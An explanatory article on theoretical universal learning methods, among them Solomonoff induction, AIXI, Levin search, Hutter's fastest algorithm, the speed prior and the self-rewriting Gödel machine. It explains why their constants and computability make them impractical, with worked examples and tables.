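# General-purpose learning systems that are too slow to use, and what faster hardware changes

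## What does it mean to say that a general learner exists but is too slow?

A general learner is a computer system that can learn to do well on a very wide range of tasks without anyone redesigning it for each one. People are the usual comparison, since the same person can learn chess, Portuguese and driving. Most software that learns is far narrower, but since the 1960s mathematicians and computer scientists have described a handful of methods that could in principle learn almost any task. A few of these, called universal learners, have a mathematical guarantee that covers every task or environment a computer could simulate. In their full form they have no practical use, because they need far more computing power than anyone has.

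A program is a finite list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits (zeros and ones). Since each bit can take two values, there are about 2^l programs of length l bits, or roughly a thousand of 10 bits and a million of 20. A learning algorithm is a program whose performance improves with data. For instance, a simple spam filter attaches a number to each word and adjusts those numbers whenever a user flags a message as junk. Universal learners search, in one way or another, through all possible programs. If any program can capture a regularity in the data, the search will include that program. This makes universal learners general, but it also makes them slow, because there are so many programs to search.

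### The dispute between Chalmers and Schmidhuber

The idea that such learners need only faster machines was stated most sharply in an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of intelligence. The argument starts from human-level AI, so he had to address when to expect it. Some forecasters had simply extended the trend in hardware. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this method in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, but later dropped both the date and the method.

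Chalmers would not extrapolate in this way. On his reading of the history of AI, "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware", and researchers had not come close to finding the right algorithms. Pioneers of one approach after another had made optimistic predictions, and disappointment had followed, for machine learning and artificial evolution as much as for hand-written programs. He still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. In a footnote, he mentioned the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He described it as a theoretical example that nobody had implemented and that faced large practical obstacles.

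Schmidhuber replied to Chalmers's article in 2012, in one of 26 commentaries on it. He argued that the algorithms Chalmers thought were missing had already been written down. In his view, the blueprint of a universal AI exists, and the only obstacle to using it in practice is a constant slowdown, a penalty that does not grow with the size of the problem.

This claim rests on a theorem by Marcus Hutter, who had been Schmidhuber's postdoc in Switzerland. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem about as quickly as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved, apart from a factor of five and some start-up time. The algorithm searches for both the program and the proof, so its user doesn't need to know either in advance. On this view, the software for finding the right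 program already exists. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) makes a parallel claim about agents that act in an unknown world, saying that it reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions".

In one paragraph of *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to Schmidhuber's commentary. He said he lacked the expertise to assess it fully, but that experience gave reason for some caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks. He was wary because the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory, and he asked for evidence that a version powerful enough to matter could be practical within the next century or so.

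Chalmers did not dispute any of the mathematics. Much of the disagreement is about what it takes for an algorithm to "exist", a word that can describe at least three different situations.

### Three senses of "exists"

A method can be defined even if no computer can carry it out. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that fit its experience, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter wrote that nobody could implement it. AIXI is uncomputable, not just slow, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that take a long time. More computing power can bring an approximation closer to AIXI, but no computer, however fast, can run AIXI itself.

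A method can also exist as a program that would eventually finish, but too late to be useful. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits running for at most t steps per decision, and it needs on the order of t·2^l steps for each decision. Even if the programs were limited to 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and a single step each, a supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years per decision. Hutter expected a direct implementation to work, at best, in toy environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, calls AIXI well understood as mathematics and the algorithms that approximate it "still impractical".

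Finally, a method can exist as a prototype that runs today but takes too much time and money for what it delivers. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code and tests the changes on programming tasks, where the original Gödel machine would require a proof. One run took about two weeks and incurred significant fees for commercial language models. Over 80 rewrites, the program's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. It resembles the original Gödel machine only loosely, because it lacks the guarantee that proofs provided, has so far improved itself only at coding, and leaves its underlying language model unchanged. But cheaper computing would directly help a system like this, and neural networks were in roughly the same position for a long time before hardware became fast enough.

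Like AIXItl, the algorithm behind Schmidhuber's reply could run on an ordinary computer and would eventually finish, given enough time and memory. Whether it would finish soon enough to be useful depends on the growth rate and constants of its running time.

### Growth rates and constants

Computer scientists usually judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. Looking for one name in an unsorted list takes linear time: a list twice as long takes twice as long to read. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes n²(2n − 1) operations, or roughly 2n³. That is a polynomial growth rate (n raised to a fixed power), and doubling n multiplies the work by about eight. Trying every setting of a lock with n on-off switches takes 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. That is exponential growth. At a billion steps a second the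 three part company quickly:

| Input size n | Linear (n steps) | Polynomial (n³ steps) | Exponential (2^n steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.05 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

In the same amount of time, a computer twice as fast can handle inputs twice as large in the linear column, about 26% larger in the cubic column, and one switch larger in the exponential column.

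Theorists mostly ignore constants, the parts of the running time that stay the same whatever the input. They do this because, once inputs are large enough, the method whose running time grows more slowly is faster regardless of the constants. But real inputs may not be that large. For example, some methods for multiplying n-by-n matrices take work that grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. Hutter pointed out in 2002 that their constant was so large that the schoolbook method was faster at every size that came up in practice. He added that the usual notation for growth rates does not distinguish a constant of 10^42 from a constant of 1.

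Constants come in two kinds. A constant factor multiplies the whole running time. Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time until one produces a checkable solution, has a factor of about 2^l, where l is the length of the program that succeeds. An additive constant is a start-up cost that does not grow with the size of the input. Hutter's algorithm gets rid of the huge factor on the main running time and pays for it largely at the start. Its time on an input x is at most

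5·t(x) + d·b(x) + c

where t(x) is a proven limit on the running time of the fast program, b(x) is the time needed to work out that limit (often very little by comparison), and c and d are constants that do not depend on x. The 5 is the remarkable part. The trouble is in c (and d is enormous too). Hutter's estimate of c contains the term 2^(L+1), where L is the length in bits of the shortest proof that the fast program is correct and meets its time limit. Suppose that the proof takes only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which would be astonishingly short. The term then comes to about 2 × 10^301. A supercomputer at a billion billion steps a second, running since the Big Bang, would have completed around 4 × 10^35.

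Schmidhuber had made the same point a decade before his reply to Chalmers, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. He compared the situation to an Olympic 100-metre final, where the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but takes no comfort from that. He wrote that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe, and he called both Levin's search and Hutter's "academic exercises". He proposed shrinking the constant by reusing solutions to earlier tasks. A claim of "only a constant slowdown" can therefore be correct whether the slowdown is a factor of five or a number with 300 digits.

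### What "practical" requires

"Slow" in this debate means needing a lot of computation, and a slow method can still need very little data. Hutter deliberately separated the two, using RSA encryption as one example. RSA scrambles messages with a public number that is the product of two large primes. Someone with the scrambled message and the public number already has all the information needed to read it, so further examples would teach a learner almost nothing. Finding the two primes, however, takes an enormous amount of computation. AIXI's optimality concerns how much a learner gets out of its experience, regardless of how much computation that takes.

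Machine learning researchers usually measure computation in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.25, and a current data-centre chip for AI performs on the order of 10^15 of them a second. Multiplying the FLOPs that a task needs by the price of a FLOP gives roughly the cost per task, which has to compete with the cost of a specialised program or a person doing the same job. It also matters whether the cost recurs. Zhang and colleagues spent two weeks on a search that produced an agent they could keep using. With a newer language model inside it, that agent solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample, while the agent they had started from solved 19.0% with the same new model. Testing every candidate on the full benchmark during the search would have been too expensive, so they tested each one on 10 tasks, those that could still edit code on 50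 more, and only the best performers on another 140.

Waiting time is a separate constraint, because extra machines shorten a job only where its parts can run in parallel. In the SWE-bench run, two rewrites proceeded at once, but each agent had to be finished before it could produce descendants, and the whole run yielded about one new agent every four hours. Some waits don't depend on computers. Genewein and colleagues note that an experiment on an organism or an economy that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run in real time. A learner that steers a car also needs its answer in a fraction of a second, however little the computation costs.

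A method can require a feasible amount of arithmetic but too much memory to be practical. A search that explores its options level by level has to store many half-finished candidates, and when they no longer fit on the chip, the computer must move them to disk. Schmidhuber estimated the resulting slowdown at a factor of 10,000 or more.

Energy would still limit computation however cheap chips became. Genewein and colleagues list several physical bounds, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, well below what today's chips use. Even at that minimum, searching through all 200-bit programs and erasing one bit per program would take the Sun's entire output for nearly 400,000 years. A computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a large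 one.

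## How do the universal learners of theory work?

A learner that considers every possible program must divide its belief, or its computing time, among infinitely many candidates. Most universal learners give a program of l bits the weight 2^−l. This weight comes from the probability of producing that particular program by flipping a coin for each bit.

The weights must add up to at most 1. They do, however many programs there are, as long as no program is the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where each program ends. Mathematicians call this bound the Kraft inequality, and several of the running times below depend on it.

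### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting how a sequence of bits will continue. It considers every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, x, and adds up their weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

This sum, Solomonoff's prior, is the probability that a computer fed coin flips prints something that starts with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The division drops the programs that got the data wrong and rescales the weights of the rest.

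The real sum has infinitely many terms, but four programs are enough to show how it behaves. The lengths here are invented:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 4 bits | 32/512 | 00000000… |
| B: print 01 forever | 5 bits | 16/512 | 01010101… |
| C: print 010101, then 0 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 01010100… |
| D: print 010101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 01010111… |

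All four programs start with 0, so the first bit rules none of them out. For the second bit, A predicts 0 and the others predict 1. A holds 32 of the 50 shares, so the method gives 0 a probability of 64%. If the second bit is 1, A is ruled out, and B, C and D agree up to the sixth bit. For the seventh, B and C predict 0 and D predicts 1, which gives 0 a probability of 17/18, or 94%. If the seventh bit is 1, B and C are ruled out and only D remains, although it held just one of the 18 shares left before that bit. Long programs have little influence at first, but they can determine the predictions once the data rule out the shorter ones.

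The guarantee covers any source of bits whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including noisy ones such as a biased coin. Call the source μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities (its Kolmogorov complexity). At each bit, one can take the squared gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Hutter, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives Solomonoff's result that the expected sum of these squared gaps, over the whole infinite sequence, is less than

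ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

where ln 2 is about 0.69 and the constant depends on the choice of computer. If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total is below about 693 plus the constant. Since an infinite number of gaps add up to a finite total, the gaps must shrink towards zero.

Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. Let H be the quantity above, and let E be the expected number of mistakes by an ideal predictor that knows the source. A predictor that always guesses the bit to which Solomonoff's method assigns the higher probability makes at most H + √(4EH + H²) more mistakes than the ideal predictor. For a source with no randomness, E = 0 and the bound becomes 2H. That is about 1,400 mistakes in total for a 1,000-bit source (again leaving out the constant). If the source is so noisy that the ideal predictor makes a million mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes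 at most about 53,000 more.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a related bound in one line, and the proof shows where the method's power comes from. A predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so it loses 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8. A weighted mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a member with weight w gave it, because that member's contribution is part of the sum. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that member's by at most −log₂ w, which is l bits if the weight is 2^−l. If a predictor with a 100-bit program has weight 2^−100, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that predictor over the entire future. This holds for every sequence, even one that no program generates.

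That proof works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1, even if shorter programs don't get larger ones, although the choice of weights changes the size of each penalty. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't clear what Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds to the explanation of why the method predicts well. That seems right about the guarantee, but the preference does determine which predictors the mixture can match with a small penalty.

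No finite amount of computation is enough to calculate the sum exactly, because it includes the same never-ending programs that make AIXI uncomputable. A computer can only keep running more programs for longer, which gradually raises the total.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method watches a sequence without affecting it. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also has to act. In each cycle k it performs an action aₖ and receives a perception xₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. Its lifetime ends at cycle m. It chooses its action by this formula, in which the symbol in brackets after each sign is the quantity that varies:

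aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−l(q)

It is easiest to read from the right.

- Σ(q) 2^−l(q) adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly the perceptions x₁ to xₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment. The early perceptions have already happened, so a program that gets them wrong contributes nothing. This is Solomonoff's prior with the agent's actions as an extra input.
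- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ(x) averages over the perceptions that might come next, since the agent can't choose what it will see.
- Each max(a) picks the best action at a later cycle. It stands to the right of the sums over earlier perceptions because by then the agent will have seen them and can react.
- argmax(aₖ) returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, receives a new perception and calculates everything again.

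A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose a machine has two levers and only two programs still fit the agent's experience. Under both, the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever always gives 0 under a 10-bit program and always gives 3 under a 12-bit program. The second program has a quarter of the first one's weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. With one pull remaining, the expected reward is 1 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls left. With ten pulls remaining, always pulling left yields 10. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it has an 80% chance of getting 0 and then 1 on each of the other nine pulls, and a 20% chance of getting 3 on all ten. The expected total is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, so AIXI experiments, as it would with as few as three pulls remaining. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because the formula already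 includes the value of information.

The formula leaves only one setting open, the lifetime m. Any fixed number is arbitrary, and with the usual exponential discount on later rewards, the agent hardly looks beyond some fixed distance. Hutter considers a discount under which the agent plans about as far ahead as it has already lived. He compares this to people of age k, who rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

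AIXI has weaker guarantees than Solomonoff induction. Its probabilities converge to the true ones along the history it experiences, with the same ln 2 · K(μ) bound. But Hutter could only "expect" the agent's behaviour to be optimal in a universal sense, and he reported that no useful bound on lost reward can depend on K(μ) alone. This is because an agent's mistake can permanently limit its later options, whereas a predictor's mistake doesn't change the rest of the sequence. For example, if an agent picks the wrong one of two doors and it locks behind the agent forever, the agent can't go back and try the other.

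Hutter later proved two more limited results, which Schmidhuber (2003) summarises in *Gödel Machines*. The first is that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. The second is that if some single policy can approach the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then the version of AIXI built on that class does so too. A class that contains both the environment where the left door locks and the one where the right door locks does not meet this condition.

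AIXI has to compute the same infinite sum over programs and also search a tree of possible futures. With only 4 actions, 16 possible perceptions and a plan of 10 cycles, it has to compare 64^10 futures, or about 10^18.

### Levin search

Solomonoff induction and AIXI use 2^−l as a degree of belief in a program of length l, whereas in 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin used it as the program's share of running time. His method applies wherever a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, even if nobody knows how to find one. For example, the factors of a large number can be checked by multiplying them. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) lists modern examples, such as writing code that has to pass given tests or proving a theorem with a proof checker.

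On an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time, Levin search goes like this:

1. Set a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Take the programs in order of length, up to log₂ T bits, and run each one for T·2^−l steps.
3. Check whatever a program outputs. If it solves the problem, stop.
4. If no program succeeded, double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose that some program of l bits finds and checks a solution in t steps. It succeeds once its share, T·2^−l, reaches t, which happens when T reaches 2^l·t. A round takes at most T steps, because by the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most T. Since T doubles each round, all the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last round's T, so the total is below 2T. Chedid (2017) gives this argument in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits it to Solomonoff, and arrives at a bound of 2^(l+1)·t. That bound assumes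 that T lands exactly on 2^l·t. If the doubling overshoots, the total can be up to twice as large.

For a toy example, take the problem of finding a factor of 91 and a language that has one program of each length. The 1-bit program prints 2 and stops. The 2-bit program loops forever. The 3-bit program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number divides evenly. It needs six trials to reach 7, one step to print it and one to check it, or 8 steps in all. The longer programs do nothing useful. The search offers these numbers of steps:

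| Budget T | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

The 3-bit program gets its 8 steps in the sixth round, when T = 2^3 × 8 = 64. Even if every program used its full share, the search would have taken at most 113 steps by then, within the bound of 2^4 × 8 = 128. The program that loops forever slows the search only a little, because the search stops it whenever its share runs out.

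Someone who already knew which program to run would have needed 8 steps instead of 113. If the same trial-division program had been 30 bits long instead of 3, which is still less than four typed characters, the last budget would have been 2^30 × 8, or about 8.6 billion steps. The multiplier depends on the length of the solution program, not on the number to be factored.

A constant factor can be enormous, as a cruder search called SIMPLE shows. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, describe how it works. SIMPLE numbers all programs and gives the first one every second step, the second one every second step of what remains, and so on. Program number k therefore runs about 2^k times slower than it would alone. Since there are about a million programs of 20 bits, a 20-bit program can have a number near a million, which makes the slowdown about 2^1,000,000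 instead of Levin's 2^20. Yet Hutter pointed out that SIMPLE is slower than Levin search by no more than a constant factor, because Levin search is one of the programs that SIMPLE runs. That factor is 2^k, where k is the number of Levin search in SIMPLE's list.

The length l also depends on the language. In 1985, Solomonoff proposed giving earlier solutions short names in the language, so that a new program that reuses them is short too. Each bit saved halves the search. Achille and Soatto generalize the bound so that any probability distribution over programs can replace 2^−l. A learner that raises the probability of the right program a thousandfold then cuts the bound by the same factor.

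### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search only works if checking an answer is fast. Matrix multiplication is a problem because the obvious way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again. Hutter's algorithm, now often called HSEARCH, is the one behind Schmidhuber's "constant slowdown". It avoids this problem by searching for proofs about programs. The user supplies an input x and a precise specification of a function, such as a slow program that computes it. The algorithm then runs three processes side by side.

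1. The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p computes the specified function and never exceeds some time limit, it adds p and the limit to a list.
2. The second, also with 10%, works out what the listed limits come to for the input x and keeps track of the lowest. It shares out its time by weight, as in Levin search.
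3. The third, with 80%, takes the program with the lowest limit so far and runs it for 1 step, then starts again with 2, then 4, then 8. Each time it uses whichever program is the current favourite. When one finishes, its output is the answer.

The output needs no checking because a proof has already shown that it is correct. Only one candidate at a time gets a large share of the computing time, so the main running time is not multiplied by a factor of 2^l.

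The factor of 5 comes out of the third process. Suppose that it has found the fast program, whose limit on this input is t steps. The run that finally succeeds has a length k of at most 2t, because the lengths double. All the runs together, including the abandoned ones, take less than 2k steps, hence at most 4t. At 80% of the computer's time, 4t steps take 5t. Hutter notes that a larger share for the third process would bring the factor as close to 4 as one likes, at the price of slowing the other two. (Schmidhuber has quoted a factor close to 1, which the 2002 proof doesn't reach.)

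The long start-up time comes from the first process, which may have to go through nearly 2^(L+1) proofs before it reaches the right one, which is L bits long. Checking a proof takes on the order of L² steps, and the 10% share and the doubling add another factor of 40. A second constant multiplies the time needed to work out the limit. If the program takes 100 bits and its limit takes 50, that constant is 40·2^150, or about 6 × 10^46.

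With a 1,000-bit proof, the factor of 5 applies to HSEARCH only on inputs so large that the fast program would need more than 10^302 steps. On any smaller input, the proof search would find nothing useful in time. If the user had supplied a slow program, the third process would keep running it until a proof turned up, and would finish in at most about five times the program's normal running time. In practice, then, the asymptotically fastest algorithm would be slower than running the user's program directly.

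If the algorithm saves its list of proofs, it spends the constant start-up time only once for each function. Hutter also suggested using better theorem provers to shrink this constant. Chedid claims to remove it with a variant that is slower than the best program only by a factor of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. But his derivation assumes that the search ends within the fast program's time limit. His procedure does not finish writing out a proof of L bits until its limit reaches L·2^L steps, so the search still takes time exponential in L.

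The guarantee also depends on a good time limit that is quick to compute. For problems such as the travelling salesman, where the limit is hard to get, HSEARCH reverts to a large constant factor like Levin's. Restricting the search to provable programs makes a "fastest" program possible. In the 1960s the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster and longer ones.

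### AIXItl

Neither Levin search nor HSEARCH can control an agent. A behaviour's value depends on all the reward it will bring, and as Schmidhuber points out, testing one behaviour to the end would take the learner's whole life. AIXItl uses proof search to choose among the programs within its limits l and t without trying them out.

AIXItl has each candidate program output both an action and a rating, the program's own estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. It uses these estimates because no program can compute the ideal rating, the reward that AIXI would expect from each candidate, and Hutter found approximations too crude to use directly. To rule out inflated ratings, AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a proof, of at most some fixed length P, that its rating never exceeds its true expected value.

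Before its first cycle, AIXItl writes out all strings of P bits, keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind, and collects the programs of at most l bits that they cover. In every cycle, it runs all the collected programs on the history, cuts off any that exceed t steps, and performs the action of the program with the highest rating. The selected program may change from cycle to cycle. Each decision requires running up to about 2^l programs for up to t steps each, and the initial setup takes on the order of P²·2^P additional steps.

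AIXItl is guaranteed to always have at least as high a rating as any agent that stays within l and t and has a proof within P. As all three limits grow, its behaviour converges to that of AIXI. The guarantee is limited because it depends on the ratings and proofs. An excellent program whose rating is too low will lose to a mediocre one with an accurate rating, and an excellent program is excluded if no proof within P bits shows that its rating isn't too high. Hutter lists both as open problems. He also thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would probably be very difficult.

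### The speed prior

Solomonoff's prior does not depend on running time, so a short program that would run for longer than the age of the universe gets the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that this gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. If the world's data come from a process with limited computing time, a predictor can give slow programs less weight, which also makes the prior computable.

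The simplest version comes from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*:

S(x) = Σ 2^−l(p) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit of length. A 10-bit program that takes about a million steps (2^20) therefore has the same weight, 2^−30, as a 20-bit program that takes about a thousand (2^10). Schmidhuber's original prior comes to nearly the same formula with 2^−2l in place of 2^−l, so it favours short programs more strongly. Under his version the 10-bit program in this example would have about a thousand times the weight of the other.

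All the strings that need more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t. For example, all the strings that no program can print within a million steps together get a probability of at most one in a million. As the data grow longer, programs much slower than the fastest one stop contributing to the prediction.

Ignoring slow programs weakens the guarantee. Filan and colleagues proved that their prior predicts well if a computer can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. The bound on its total error grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, n, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's predictor is fixed. For a source without randomness, the number of mistakes is at most of order log n. They proved the same for Schmidhuber's prior on such sources but had no result for it on noisy ones.

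Both priors are computable, but slow to compute. The best method that Filan and colleagues found for their own prior takes doubly exponential time, growing like 2^(2^n), which is about 10^308 at n = 10. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, and Filan and colleagues proved that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time in general. Schmidhuber's needs only polynomial time on sequences that are easy to compute. Even then, the calculation has to reach the program that generates the data, which under Levin's schedule takes about 2^l times that program's own running time, where l is its length in bits.

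### The Gödel machine

Levin search, HSEARCH and AIXItl all have a fixed search procedure at their core, and its huge constants slow them down however much they learn. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine so that it could replace its search procedure too. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, which may be poor, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the entire system, including itself.

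To reason about itself, the machine needs axioms that describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, its complete initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. This function is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life. Time spent searching for proofs counts against this total, because the machine could have used that time to earn reward.

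The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite together with a proof, step by step. Six special instructions are the only way to add to or alter the proof. They can introduce an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record a fact about the machine's current state, among other things, and none of them can insert a false theorem as long as the axioms are true. The goal is a theorem of the form:

utility of switching to the new program at time t₁ > utility of carrying on with the present one

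If the searcher finds such a proof and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite any of the software. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts with AIXItl as its program for dealing with the world. If pressing a lever brings reward and the axioms make this easy to derive, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and press the lever.

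Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that, in a particular sense, the machine will not accept a small improvement when waiting would lead to a better one. Keeping the present program means continuing the search, so the present program's utility already includes the effects of every rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching is better is therefore a proof that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, since the new program's utility includes the effects of any changes it makes to itself.

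The guarantee is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, and the machine may take a long time to find a rewrite or never find one. The first search works much like Levin's, except that it tries short programs that print proofs instead of the proofs themselves. A program of n instructions, drawn from a set of K, gets a fraction K^−n of the search time. With 50 possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about 1 part in 10^34, so the machine would need about 10^34 times that program's running time to finish running it. A first success could speed up the search for every later proof, but the machine has to achieve it with the original searcher.

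In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If a rewrite is useful but this cannot be proved in the machine's formal system, the machine cannot make it, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no rewrite can be proved useful. The machine would then keep running its initial software for its whole lifetime. This would not violate its optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites it carries out.

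Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much either about an improvement whose value nobody can prove. But engineers often adopt changes because they worked in tests, without proof that they will keep working. A Gödel machine can act on test results only if its axioms support a proof that doing so raises expected utility. Someone would first have to write those axioms for an environment as complicated as the real world.

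## Does a method that needs unlimited computing count as a solution?

Leike and Hutter (2015) begin *On the Computability of AIXI* by asking how anyone could solve machine learning and AI with infinite computation, and they consider Solomonoff induction and AIXI as answers. People disagree about how useful such answers are to someone with a finite computer. Some objections concern computing time, which faster hardware reduces, but others would apply to AIXI even on a machine of unlimited speed.

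### The case for unbounded ideals

A computer with unlimited computing power could solve chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the best first move. The mathematician Claude Shannon described this method in a 1950 paper and estimated that there were about 10^120 possible games, far too many for any machine to search. He also proposed a practical substitute, which looks a few moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a rough score instead of playing out the rest of the game. Chess programs used versions of this for decades. Nobody ever ran the full method, but it made clear that the rough score should estimate the result if both sides played their best from that position.

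Leike and Hutter contrast chess and Go with predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew. For these, it isn't obvious what a computer should calculate even if it could calculate anything. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argued from cases like this that someone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing doesn't yet understand the problem, and that a faster computer won't help. AIXI passes this test for the problem of acting in an unknown environment, or at least comes close. But people who pass the test may still be very far from a method they can use.

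Solomonoff defended his own method in a similar way. In a 1997 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he wrote that "algorithmic probability can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". A programmer can limit how many steps each program may run, and raising the limit brings the result closer to the original definition. Sterkenburg compares this to a philosophical project to find the norms of a perfectly rational reasoner, which no person could satisfy but people could still try to get closer to.

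Genewein and colleagues explain why AIXI has produced so few practical algorithms by comparing it to thermodynamics, which did not immediately give engineers a design for a modern combustion engine. They concede that AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. The comparison is a little generous to AIXI, because thermodynamics gives engineers a limit they can use. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work. An engineer can measure how far a real engine falls short of that limit, and can raise the limit by running the engine hotter.

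The nearest equivalent for AIXI is the Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter and his former student Shane Legg proposed as a measure of machine intelligence. It is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But the score is also uncomputable, so nobody can work out exactly how far a given system falls short of AIXI.

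### Can a computer get close to AIXI?

An ideal can guide approximations only if a computer can get closer to it. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal agent to be limit-computable, which means that some program produces estimates that eventually settle on the right answer. The user can stop the program at any time and take the latest estimate, but has no general way to tell whether the estimates have settled.

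Solomonoff's predictions meet this requirement. Running more programs can only raise the sum M(x), but a prediction is the ratio of two such sums, so it can go up or down. Suppose that after a day of computing, M(x) is 0.010 and M(x1) is 0.008, which gives the next bit an 80% chance of being 1. On the second day, some slower programs reproduce the data and continue with a 0. M(x) rises to 0.020, M(x1) stays at 0.008, and the probability of a 1 drops to 40%. The estimate will eventually settle, but the second day of computing may have made it less accurate.

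The original version of AIXI with an infinite lifetime does not meet the requirement, at least for some choices of the computer that defines program length. Leike and Hutter proved that it is not limit-computable in those cases and identified two causes.

The first is that two actions may tie, with exactly the same expected reward. Either will do, but a program that keeps refining its estimates may put one slightly ahead, then the other, and go on switching forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin, ε, of the best.

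The second cause is that the original definition of AIXI counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, while some of the programs in its mixture stop producing perceptions at some point, as if the world had ended. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then no more reward for eternity. The original AIXI presses the second button. To apply its rule, a computer would have to establish that a program never stops producing output, and running the program for a finite time can't confirm that. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that rewards received before an ending also count. With this change and the margin ε, AIXI becomes limit-computable even with an infinite lifetime. A version with a fixed lifetime needs only the margin.

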